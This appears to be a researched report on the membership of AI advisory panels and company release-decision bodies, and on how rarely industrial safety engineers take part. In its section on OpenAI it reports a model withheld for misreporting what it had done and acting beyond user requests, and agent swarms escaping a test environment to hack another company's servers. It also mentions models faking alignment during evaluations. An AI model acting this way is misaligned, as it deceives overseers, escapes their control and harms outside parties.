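# Who sits on AI safety and governance bodies, and how far practising safety engineers take part

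## Who counts as a practising safety engineer, and what counts as taking part in a decision?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, and AI governance covers the laws, standards and company policies that direct that work. Boards and safety teams at AI companies decide whether to release a model, committees write technical standards, and governments appoint expert panels and run testing institutes. Much of the attention goes to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

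Nuclear power, aviation and chemical manufacturing have long had to deal with rare, catastrophic accidents, and they have a profession whose job is to prevent them. Some of its members complain that systems safety engineers are not "in the room" when people decide how to handle AI. That is a factual complaint, but it is hard to check because "safety engineer" and "taking part" can both be defined broadly or narrowly. A former airline executive on an AI panel can be mistaken for a safety expert. An engineer who sends a regulator six pages of comments takes part in a decision, but not in the same way as a commissioner who votes on it.

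### What safety engineers do

A safety engineer works out how a plant, vehicle or process could hurt people and tries to prevent it. Some of this work happens during design, but much of it comes later, when the engineer checks that maintenance crews actually test the alarms, investigates near misses, and notices when a modification has removed a protection.

In a hazard and operability study, a common form of hazard analysis, a small team of designers, operators and maintenance staff goes through the drawings and asks of each quantity what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none. For a petrol tank that fills from a pipeline, "more level" means that petrol overflows and forms a cloud of vapour on the ground, which a spark could ignite, causing an explosion. The team looks for possible causes, such as a stuck level gauge that shows operators a half-full tank while the pump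 keeps running. It also looks for safeguards, such as a separate high-level switch that shuts the inlet valve. Someone who has worked on such a site then asks when anyone last tested that switch and whether the technician reconnected it afterwards. The team writes down what needs fixing and who will fix it.

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely the same accident is by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. Suppose the gauge sticks during filling once in ten years, the switch fails one time in a hundred when it is needed, and the operator misses every other warning sign one time in ten. The tank then overflows about 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If one badly trained technician looks after both the gauge and the switch, the real rate could be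 far higher, so analysts spend much of their effort looking for shared causes like this.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the tank, the main claim might be that the site can store petrol at a given filling rate with a tolerable risk of overflow. Test records, the hazard study and the risk assessment would support it. If the owner doubles the filling rate, or a developer builds houses by the fence, someone has to make the argument again.

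### Four occupations that are easy to confuse

A practising safety engineer is someone whose job is, or recently was, to keep a hazardous plant, vehicle or process safe through design assurance, operation, maintenance or hazard analysis. Operating experience is time spent running, maintaining or directly supervising a hazardous installation or aircraft. A control-room operator or an airline mechanic may have decades of operating experience without an engineering degree. The word "practitioner" covers both safety engineers and people with operating experience.

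Executives of industrial firms are a different group. They control the safety budget and may answer in court for an accident, but many built their careers in finance, law or sales. Academics who study risk may understand the mathematics of a risk assessment better than anyone at the plant, but may never have had to decide whether an odd reading justifies a shutdown. Machine-learning engineers build and train AI models. Some work on safety full time, for instance by testing models for dangerous abilities, and at an AI company "safety engineer" may well mean one of them. They know far more about AI than a refinery engineer does, but they usually lack experience of keeping a dangerous installation safe over years of ordinary use.

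Hilary Babcock, an infectious disease researcher, thinks such experience adds something that reading can't supply. She sat on a federal committee on hospital infections until the government ended it. In Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), she said that officials know the literature but don't work in hospitals, so they have no intuitive sense of what it takes to turn findings into workable guidance. She is defending her own former committee, and her field is medicine rather than engineering, but the question about the disconnected switch draws on the same sort of knowledge.

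### Deciding, drafting and advising

Some bodies make decisions, some draft texts, and others give advice. When a nuclear regulator grants a licence or a company's board approves a product, the decision stands unless a court or legislature reopens it. A standards committee writes a text that binds nobody until a law, contract or customer adopts it. An advisory body gives advice that the deciding authority can reject. For example, the expert committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactor safety can criticise an application but cannot refuse it.

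In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, now part of the U.S. Code (2024), sets this last limit by law. It restricts such committees to a function that is "advisory only" and leaves the decision to the responsible official or agency. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year and gave a median size of 16 members for an earlier year. The number of committees has since dropped. Michigan Public reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 150 science agency committees shut down by the government in 2025.

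People can take part in such work in several roles. An employee of the regulator or the company does it as a job. A personal-capacity member is on a committee for their own expertise and speaks for no organisation, whereas a representative member speaks for one, such as a pilots' union or a manufacturer. A commenter has no seat and responds in writing to a public consultation.

US law distinguishes sharply between the two kinds of committee member. A personal-capacity member normally becomes a "special government employee", a temporary official who serves for no more than 130 days in a year. These members must use their own best judgment and disclose their finances, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) explains. Representatives have neither duty, and agencies expect them to be partial and don't review them for conflicts of interest. An agency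 should choose between the two labels according to what it wants from the member. The Commerce Department (2017) tells its staff to appoint special government employees for expert opinion and representatives for the positions of interested groups. But Congress's auditors reported in 2004, in GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees*, that some agencies had appointed experts as "representatives" of their own field, which spared them the conflict review. So an engineer from a reactor manufacturer might sit on a committee under either label, and their duties would depend on which one the agency chose.

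### How a US rule gets made, and where people get in

Rule-making is the legal procedure a regulator follows to propose, consult on and issue binding rules. The usual American form, "notice and comment", comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

Rulemaking begins when an agency decides that it needs a rule, sometimes because Congress has ordered one. *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (Office of the Federal Register, 2013) lists other common prompts, including accidents, new data, recommendations from advisory committees and petitions from the public. Committee members of both kinds can therefore take part before any text exists. So can an engineer with no seat on a committee, because the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) gives every interested person the right to petition for a new rule or for the repeal of an old one.

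The agency's employees then write a draft. They may first publish an advance notice asking for information, or invite interested groups to negotiate the terms among themselves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can also set up an aviation rulemaking committee. It can choose which organisations sit on the committee without advertising the places, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply (FAA, *The Federal Aviation Administration Rulemaking and Federal Advisory Committees Manual*, 2024).

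If the draft rule is significant, it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that checks its costs and benefits and whether it fits the president's policy. Independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were long exempt from this review, but the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) now requires them to submit their drafts too.

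Next the agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may comment. Agencies typically allow at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The Act sets no period, and the executive order on regulatory review recommends at least 60 days, as the Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) notes. The agency must base its decision on the whole record of data, expert opinion and argument, not on how many comments favour or oppose the rule. A maintenance engineer who submits failure records the agency has never seen can therefore, in principle, influence the rule more than ten thousand form letters.

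The agency's staff read the comments, then change the proposal or drop it. If the final rule is significant, they send it back to the White House for a second review. The agency then publishes the rule with its reasons and its replies to the comments, and the rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later. Congress can still overturn it, and a court can strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily or skipped a required step.

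Only an agency's employees work on the text from start to finish. Commenters usually join after the agency has committed to a proposal. An agency can also issue guidance without giving notice or taking comments, and can do the same with a binding rule if it shows good cause, such as an emergency.

### The balance requirement

The Federal Advisory Committee Act also requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee performs. The Act does not list occupations that must be represented, so a refinery safety committee with no one who had ever worked in a refinery would not automatically violate it, although a critic could argue that the committee fails the "functions" requirement. An agency that sets up a committee at its own discretion must also file a plan describing how it will achieve balance. The FAA instructs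 its offices to include people with relevant qualifications and experience on any committee that needs technical expertise.

Brown (2008), in *Fairly Balanced*, found that officials apply the requirement unevenly, judging expert members on professional competence and representatives on their political interests. If Brown is right, officials could accept a panel of sixteen highly competent professors without anyone asking whether it needed a plant manager.

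Courts have also done little to enforce it. According to *The Justiciability of Fair Balance under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, judges mostly either decline to review balance or defer heavily to the agency. A judge did review it in a recent case about the committee that advises on vaccine policy, after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members and appointed his own. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found that only 6 of the 15 members then serving appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines, although the committee's charter required such expertise (AJMC, 2026). The finding was preliminary. Murphy held that the medical groups bringing the case had a strong likelihood of winning their claim about balance, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee*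 (2026). The government appealed against the part of the order that blocked 13 appointees. At the hearing on October 6, the appeals court's chief judge complained that Murphy had not explained his legal authority for blocking them, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026).

The charter in Murphy named the expertise required. If a charter names none, a challenger would have to get the same result by relying only on the words "fairly balanced", which looks much harder.

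### The counting rule

Murphy went through the members and asked what each had done. The same method works for safety engineers, with each member of a body listed in one of three categories. A *current practitioner* holds a job as a safety engineer or in operations, maintenance or their direct supervision at a hazardous installation or on aircraft. A *former practitioner* once held such a job. Everyone else is listed as having *no such experience on record*. Someone who retired last year still fits the definition of a practising safety engineer, but is listed as a former practitioner.

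An airline's chief executive is classed as "no such experience on record", despite being responsible for the whole fleet, unless a biography lists work such as ten years as a line pilot or a period running a maintenance hangar. Either job would make the chief executive a "former practitioner". A professor of risk analysis is also classed as "no such experience on record", even with many papers on reactor accidents, unless the professor once worked in a plant's safety department. A former licensed reactor operator is a former practitioner, even after spending the past decade writing policy papers.

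The rule will undercount people with relevant experience. Official biographies are often only a paragraph long, with room for the present post and a few honours but not for six years on an oil platform in the 1990s. An entry of "No such experience on record" therefore doesn't show that a person has none, and any total is best read as a minimum. The rule can also overstate experience, since it records two years at a chemical works long ago the same way as a whole career that ended last month.

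A seat on a committee is also a poor measure of influence, because a membership list doesn't show whether anyone acted on the members' advice. Juan Meza, a mathematician, told Michigan Public about a committee that advised the Department of Energy's leaders against an investment in supercomputers, and the leaders reluctantly accepted the advice. Kelly Holley-Bockelmann, an astrophysicist who advised NASA, remembered offering expertise that nobody acted on. A federal committee on long COVID had 14 members, including a patient and a paediatrician who treats children with the disease, but the government abolished it before it ever met.

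## Who sits on the panels that advise governments on AI?

Since 2024 the United Nations, the European Union and the United States have created four panels to advise governments on AI, with a total of 296 seats. The US panel closed in March 2025, and the other three are still operating.

The table applies the counting rule to these panels. It gives no number for the two EU panels because the European Commission, the EU's executive, sums up their members by sector or type of employer, which doesn't show whether a professor, for example, once worked in a plant. A count would require checking each member's biography.

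| Panel | What it advises on | Members | How members got their seats | Practitioners on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI | 40 | Open call, over 2,600 applications | 0 |
| EU AI Act Scientific Panel | General-purpose AI models | 60 | Open call, over 1,000 applicants | No count |
| EU AI Act Advisory Forum | The whole AI Act | 174 | Open call, over 700 applications | No count |
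| US AI Safety and Security Board (closed 2025) | AI in critical infrastructure | 22 at the start | The department's own choice | 1 former |

### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes a yearly report on non-military AI. Its members present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every UN member state. The UN scheduled the Dialogue's first full session for July 2026 in Geneva. The panel has no power to set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

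The UN ran a five-week open call for its AI panel in the autumn of 2025 and received about 65 applications for each place, from more than 140 countries. The selectors looked first for outstanding expertise "in AI and related fields", then for a mix of disciplines, regions and genders. They also took account of nominations from governments and allowed no country more than two members. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

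The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a biography of a few lines for each of the 40 members. Three-quarters of the biographies list a university affiliation. Five members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, and one of these five is also a Stanford professor. None of the biographies mentions a job in the safety, operation or maintenance of a nuclear plant, a chemical works, an aircraft or any other hazardous installation.

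A few members are borderline cases. Melahat Bilge Demirköz directs a centre in Türkiye that measures and simulates radiation in space, but she is a professor of physics. Bilal Mateen trained as a physician before he moved into digital health. That background may have given him the understanding of daily practice that Babcock thought officials lacked, but a hospital ward isn't a hazardous installation in the sense used here. Tegawendé Bissyandé's biography describes him as an engineer, and he is a professor who co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. The UN also credits some members with "applied AI, safety and infrastructure experience", without naming them or specifying what kind of safety it means.

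So the count is zero, and like any total under the counting rule it is a minimum.

The panel's subject does not by itself explain why it has no safety engineers. The UN wanted an interdisciplinary panel, and the selectors chose members from well outside computer science. One co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher, and Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights. The panel also has two professors of physics and a member who trained as a physician. It is not known whether any safety engineers were among the 2,600 applicants, so the selectors may never have had one to consider.

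The panel can still get such advice. Members may form working groups and consult outside experts informally, so they could ask a reactor engineer for help when they write about accidents, but someone on the panel would have to think of it.

### What the EU's Scientific Panel does

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those that power chatbots and AI agents. The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. A Scientific Panel of sixty experts helps the office decide which models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could affect the whole Union, and how to test for those risks.

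The panel is advisory, but it has more leverage than most advisory bodies. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of its members can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. If a third of the panel agrees, a member in charge of a task can also ask the Office to demand information from an AI company, though the Office may refuse.

Members of the AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026 about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes how they then helped write the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies for every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices.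 At their November meeting, the members planned work on model evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Most of the panel's 60 experts work in academia, according to the European Commission, and the others work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. In its announcement of the appointments, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission also said the group had experience in engineering, technical auditing and industry. It didn't say how many experts had each kind of experience, or whether the engineers had worked on software or physical systems.

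Many members come from the same few institutions. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, announced that ten of them belong to it. Five, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of one AI research centre at the University of Cambridge. Others, such as Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026), come from non-profits that work on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, sits on the EU panel, co-chairs the UN one, and chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on the risks of AI. One would expect this overlap in a young field with few senior people, but it also means that someone outside those circles would have to get in through the formal criteria alone.

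### Could a plant safety engineer get onto it?

A hypothetical engineer has worked at a refinery for 25 years and has a master's degree. She leads the site's hazard studies, wrote its safety case and has investigated a dozen near misses, but she has never published a paper. In August 2025 she reads the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) and wonders whether to apply.

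Applicants to the Commission's panel had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas. One was risk assessment, which included risk identification, modelling, estimation and safety cases. A refinery safety engineer does all of this for a living, and another area included incident response and internal audits. But the Commission wanted risk assessment "for AI and GPAI models" (GPAI means general-purpose AI), and she has only done it for a refinery. A generous reader of her application might accept that the method carries over.

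She has no doctorate, but the Commission also accepted "equivalent experience". It didn't define this, and 25 years of hazard analysis might well do.

The Commission also asked for a professional track record and "proven scientific impact", either on AI research or on "the study of AI impacts", and offered no equivalent for this requirement. She would almost certainly fail it. Her safety case has probably affected whether people get hurt more than most journal articles have, but it's about a refinery, it isn't science, and outsiders may never have seen it. An academic with three well-cited papers on safety cases for AI models would pass, even if they had never written a safety case for a working plant.

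She could get round this by doing research. If her refinery used an AI tool to predict pump failures, she might work with a local university to study how operators respond to its warnings, and publish the results. "The study of AI impacts" is broad enough to cover that. But it would take her a year or two, and the deadline was September 14.

The Commission excluded anyone who worked for, or had a contract with, a provider of an AI system or general-purpose model. In the AI Act, a provider is roughly an organisation that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. This independence rule would let a safety engineer keep her job at a refinery that only buys a prediction tool, because the refinery isn't a provider. The rule would probably exclude her if the refinery had built the tool itself, or if she worked for a manufacturer that sells control systems with AI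 in them. Taken literally, the rule in the call for applications would also exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, since that is a contract with a provider. The regulation behind it is more sensible and refers to relationships that could affect an expert's independence.

Money and time would matter too. The Commission pays members only when it appoints them to particular tasks requested by the AI Office. Otherwise it covers their travel and sometimes their subsistence. It also expects them to attend meetings regularly and help prepare them. A university may regard this as part of a professor's job, but a refinery manager may not regard it as part of an engineer's, because someone else would have to cover the hazard studies.

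The law allowed the Commission to set broader criteria. The regulation requires it to select for expertise relevant to AI or to enforcing the Act, "including expertise pertaining to applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality, as appropriate". The Commission repeated most of that clause in the call but left out the words about applied sectors, rights and equality. The regulation also lets national authorities vouch for a candidate's "scientific, sociotechnical or technical expertise" in a supporting letter, but the call mentions only scientific expertise. A letter from a national safety inspectorate about a candidate's technical skill would therefore have fitted the regulation better than the call.

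None of this breached the regulation, since "as appropriate" leaves the choice to the Commission, but its rules on nationality are much stricter. At least 48 of the 60 experts had to be citizens of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of those countries and at least one from each that produced a qualified applicant. The Commission also had to prefer the under-represented gender when two candidates were equally qualified, but it did not have to appoint anyone who had worked in a high-risk industry.

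### The case for the criteria

The Commission had good reasons to look for AI researchers. The rules on general-purpose models had just come into force, and it said in the call that it wanted expertise to support them. The AI Office needs to know how much computing power went into training a model, whether a test of its abilities can be trusted, and how easily someone could strip out its safeguards. Engineers don't learn these things by working at an industrial plant, so a panel full of plant engineers could have helped little with most of the work.

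It also had to choose from more than 1,000 applicants, according to CISPA, a German research centre for information security. A publication record is quick to check and easy to defend to rejected applicants, and it's hard to think of an equally simple test for skill in hazard analysis.

The need for independence only partly justifies these criteria, because it is a reason to exclude employees of AI companies, and the refinery engineer isn't one. The panel can issue a formal alert about a company's model and may see confidential information about it, so that company's employees plainly shouldn't be members. The UN was less strict and appointed staff of Google DeepMind and Meta, but its panel only writes reports. The refinery engineer may well be more independent of the AI industry than a professor whose laboratory it used to fund. Applicants had to declare research funding from the past five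 years, but funding that had already ended didn't disqualify them.

The panel's focus on general-purpose models is a better argument. The engineer's safety case covers one site and one set of tanks, while the developer of a general-purpose model has no stated use or setting to work from. Much of what she knows might need serious adaptation before the AI Office could use it, and researchers who study risk assessment for AI have at least started adapting such methods.

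That justifies giving most of the seats to AI specialists, but it's harder to see why it should keep someone like her off a panel of 60. Under the regulation, the Commission may give each task to a lead member and two contributors, so a handful of safety engineers could work on incident reports and safety cases while other members dealt with computing thresholds. The panel could then ask those engineers whether a company's account of an incident sounded like a real investigation.

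She could still be heard at a hearing. If three members ask for one, the panel's chair can have the Commission organise a hearing with outsiders, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. But witnesses answer members' questions, and much of her skill lies in asking questions that others haven't thought of. Her next chance at a seat would probably come in 2028, when the current two-year terms run out, though the Commission can renew them. The Commission could restore the missing words about applied sectors in the next call without a change in the law.

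### The Advisory Forum

A safety engineer seems to have a better chance of a seat on the EU's other panel, the Advisory Forum. It advises on the whole AI Act, including the rules for AI used as a safety component in machinery or in the supply of gas, water and electricity. The forum has 174 members, and about one in four applicants got a place. The European Commission says the members come from civil society, academia and industry, and that they advise on matters including technical standards and the difficulties of putting the Act into practice.

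The law also requires less of Forum members. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, they must come from a balanced range of commercial and non-commercial interests and have "recognised expertise in the field of AI". They don't need a research record, but our refinery engineer is known for work on refineries, not AI. An industrial safety institute or a union of plant workers could presumably apply as part of civil society if it could show some knowledge of AI. The Commission says it also wanted specialists in the sectors that the Act covers, so the Forum may include people who know machinery or power grids well.

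An industry can have a seat without being represented by someone who runs its equipment. Eurosmart, an association for the digital security industry, is represented on the Forum by the chief AI scientist of the identity technology company IDEMIA. An association asked for AI expertise will naturally send its AI expert. A task force of interested Eurosmart members will coordinate his contributions, so engineers without a seat could still influence them. A chemical or energy association could set up a similar task force of its safety staff.

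Members don't always seem to agree on whom they speak for, which matters when counting them. Luleå University of Technology (2026) announced that it had "secured representation" on the Forum through Professor George Nikolakopoulos, whom the Commission had appointed as an individual expert. TECNALIA (2026), a Spanish research centre, said that two of its staff "represent" it, one on the Forum and the other, Javier Del Ser, on the Scientific Panel. Yet every expert on the Scientific Panel serves in a personal capacity. Some of this is just employers promoting themselves, but an employer that sees the seat as its own may expect some say in how the member uses it.

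Critics have so far complained about a different imbalance, the small share of members from non-profits. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL, a civil society group with a member on the Forum, counted 36 people from organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total. ECNL worries that the Forum could become another place for AI businesses to lobby. It also objected that the Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members, so the Forum didn't exist while officials were working on guidelines for high-risk AI systems in the first half of 2026. Those guidelines are probably where knowledge of industrial equipment would have been most useful, so any safety engineers among the members also missed a chance to contribute.

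The Forum has only begun its work. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members elected two co-chairs in November 2026. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the digital rights group CDT Europe, represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Nunes Santos, chief operating officer of a Portuguese data analytics company, represents business. Members could choose between discussion groups on AI companions and AI agents at that meeting. There was no group on industrial control, though the AI Office did update members on industrial uses of AI. Europe's standards organisations have permanent seats on the Forum, and their committees draft the technical detail that engineers are more used to debating.

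### The Homeland Security board

The American panel's task was the closest of the four to industrial safety. The Department of Homeland Security (2024) set up the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise its Secretary on how critical infrastructure could use AI securely and withstand failures. Critical infrastructure includes power grids, pipelines, airports and chemical plants, where practising safety engineers work. The department stated in its Federal Register notice that it was not inviting applications for seats.

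The department mostly chose people who run large organisations. The 22 initial members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with civil rights leaders, academics, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. The chief executives of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, an oil and chemicals company, represented hazardous industries.

Ed Bastian of Delta made his career in finance, so he has no such experience on record. Vicki Hollub of Occidental started out as an oilfield engineer, which makes her the only former practitioner on any of these panels under the counting rule. By 2024 she was running the company and had not done that work for decades.

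Appointing chief executives has advantages. If Bastian agreed that airlines should test an AI scheduling tool in a certain way, Delta would probably do it, and he could put any technical question to a large safety department. The head of that safety department couldn't commit the company to anything. But a chief executive hears about maintenance through several layers of managers, each with some reason to make things sound better than they are. A board with two or three heads of safety alongside the executives would have had both kinds of knowledge, and the government department choosing the members was free to appoint one.

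The board lasted less than a year. On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. His stated reasons, in a letter seen by Reuters, were to end the "misuse of resources" and put national security first. In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that every president may choose his own advisers but called it "brash and shortsighted" to dismiss the old ones with no replacements ready. He urged the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate them or quickly appoint others.

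The Secretary of Homeland Security closed the AI board instead. On February 19 Trump signed an executive order that told his staff to look for unnecessary advisory committees, and the department ended eight of its own, effective March 7. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) does not assess the AI board's work, and gives only the Secretary's judgment that closing all eight was in the department's best interest. Another of the eight was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which companies that run pipelines, power stations and chemical plants had worked with officials on protecting them. Its closure removed a channel through which these companies could have sent the department their own engineers.

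## Who makes safety decisions at AI companies and government testing institutes?

None of these four panels could stop a company from releasing a model. Governments sometimes can, but AI companies usually decide for themselves, under safety policies that they wrote and can change.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Who advises inside the company | Role of the board or an outside trust |
|---|---|---|---|
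| OpenAI | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | Safety Advisory Group | A board committee can delay a release, and the board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff who write and criticise the risk reports | The board and a trust hear of decisions, and must approve them in one special case |
| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Two safety councils | Directors of its parent company, Alphabet, sit on a separate council |

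### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), staff test new frontier models for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. If it has, staff write a second report that, much like a hazard analysis, lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the evidence that the protection works.

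The group can then recommend a release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he names makes the decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". He or his delegate appoints the group's members, for a year at a time, and its chair.

OpenAI sets no formal qualifications for members and says only that the group provides a diversity of perspectives. Altman could therefore choose the refinery engineer who would probably have failed the EU's criteria.

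The Safety and Security Committee is a stronger check. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and it can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns (OpenAI, 2025). Its chair, Zico Kolter, isn't a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings. OpenAI agreed to this with California's attorney general when it restructured in 2025, and also promised to put safety and security decisions ahead of financial considerations. Kolter told reporters that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (Fortune, 2025).

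In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might be unsafe.

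This is good evidence that a company can hold back a flawed model on the advice of its machine-learning staff alone. But Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users, so safety and product quality were both reasons to hold it back. A harder test would be a model that customers want but the safety staff don't want released.

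OpenAI also plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company announced this after a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

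By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company writes that the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee "may" review and oversee these decisions, so it is unclear how many either body will see.

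### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the decision jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and write the report, and colleagues look for weak points in it. Amodei and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the plans that depend on it. The procedure includes no rule for a disagreement between them. The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves individual releases, and the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

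The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive a Risk Report after the officers have approved it. The trust is separate from the company's management and elects a majority of the board. Both bodies have to approve a report only when "marginal risk" is a major part of the case for going ahead. Suppose Anthropic concludes that a new model could help terrorists make a pathogen, but argues that releasing it would add little danger because a rival already sells an equally capable one. The board and the trust would then have to approve the report as well as the two officers.

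The trust has other ways to apply pressure. It can request an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. The board must consult the trust before changing the policy. The trust also elects most of the directors, and might replace them if they kept ignoring it.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it moved to a less binding system of public goals and Risk Reports. It argued that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

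Whether or not that is right, the change makes it matter more who decides. A rule such as "stop if the protections aren't ready" works in much the same way whoever applies it, but when two officers have to judge whether a safety argument is strong enough, a lot depends on how many such arguments they have seen fail.

Outside reviewers could make up for gaps in the officers' experience, but Anthropic wants reviewers with significant experience of testing AI models for dangerous abilities. It also wants them to know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to have the values its developers want. These requirements make sense, because a reviewer who missed the pretence might approve a worthless test, but they would also rule out the refinery engineer. Anthropic may divide a report among several specialists, so it could relax the requirements for her and ask her whether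 the protections all depend on the same weak point. For now, a full review is compulsory only when a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out so much that the public can't judge it.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's process looks the most like industrial practice. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an internal body to approve a documented safety case before a model is widely released, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. The company's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026).

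How experienced its readers are matters more than the form of the document. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and criticises Google DeepMind for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Two other groups have an advisory role. In March 2026 the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice president for responsibility, Helen King, chaired a council that checks projects against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), led the AGI Safety Council. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists their current jobs, none of which is safety engineering in the industrial sense. Counting the safety engineers in these groups and the Launch Review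 forum would require the members' full career histories.

### What the decision-makers did before

Counting is easier for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, because its members are public figures. Kolter directs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models robust, OpenAI said when he joined its board. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions and later founded a non-profit working on the same problem. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora and was chief technology officer of Facebook, according to Inside Philanthropy. Paul Nakasone is a retired army general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command.

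None of the four has any recorded experience as a safety practitioner. Nakasone perhaps comes closest, since he ran large operations in which a mistake could do serious damage, but defending computer networks against attackers is a different job from keeping a hazardous plant safe. Nicole Seligman, a lawyer, may be a fifth member. She sat on the committee in 2024 and was still on the Foundation's board in June 2026.

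The two chief executives don't change the total. Altman made his career in start-ups and investment, while Amodei trained as a physicist and then worked as an AI researcher. Jared Kaplan, another physicist and a co-founder of Anthropic, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. The 2026 policy describes the post but doesn't name its holder or require any particular background.

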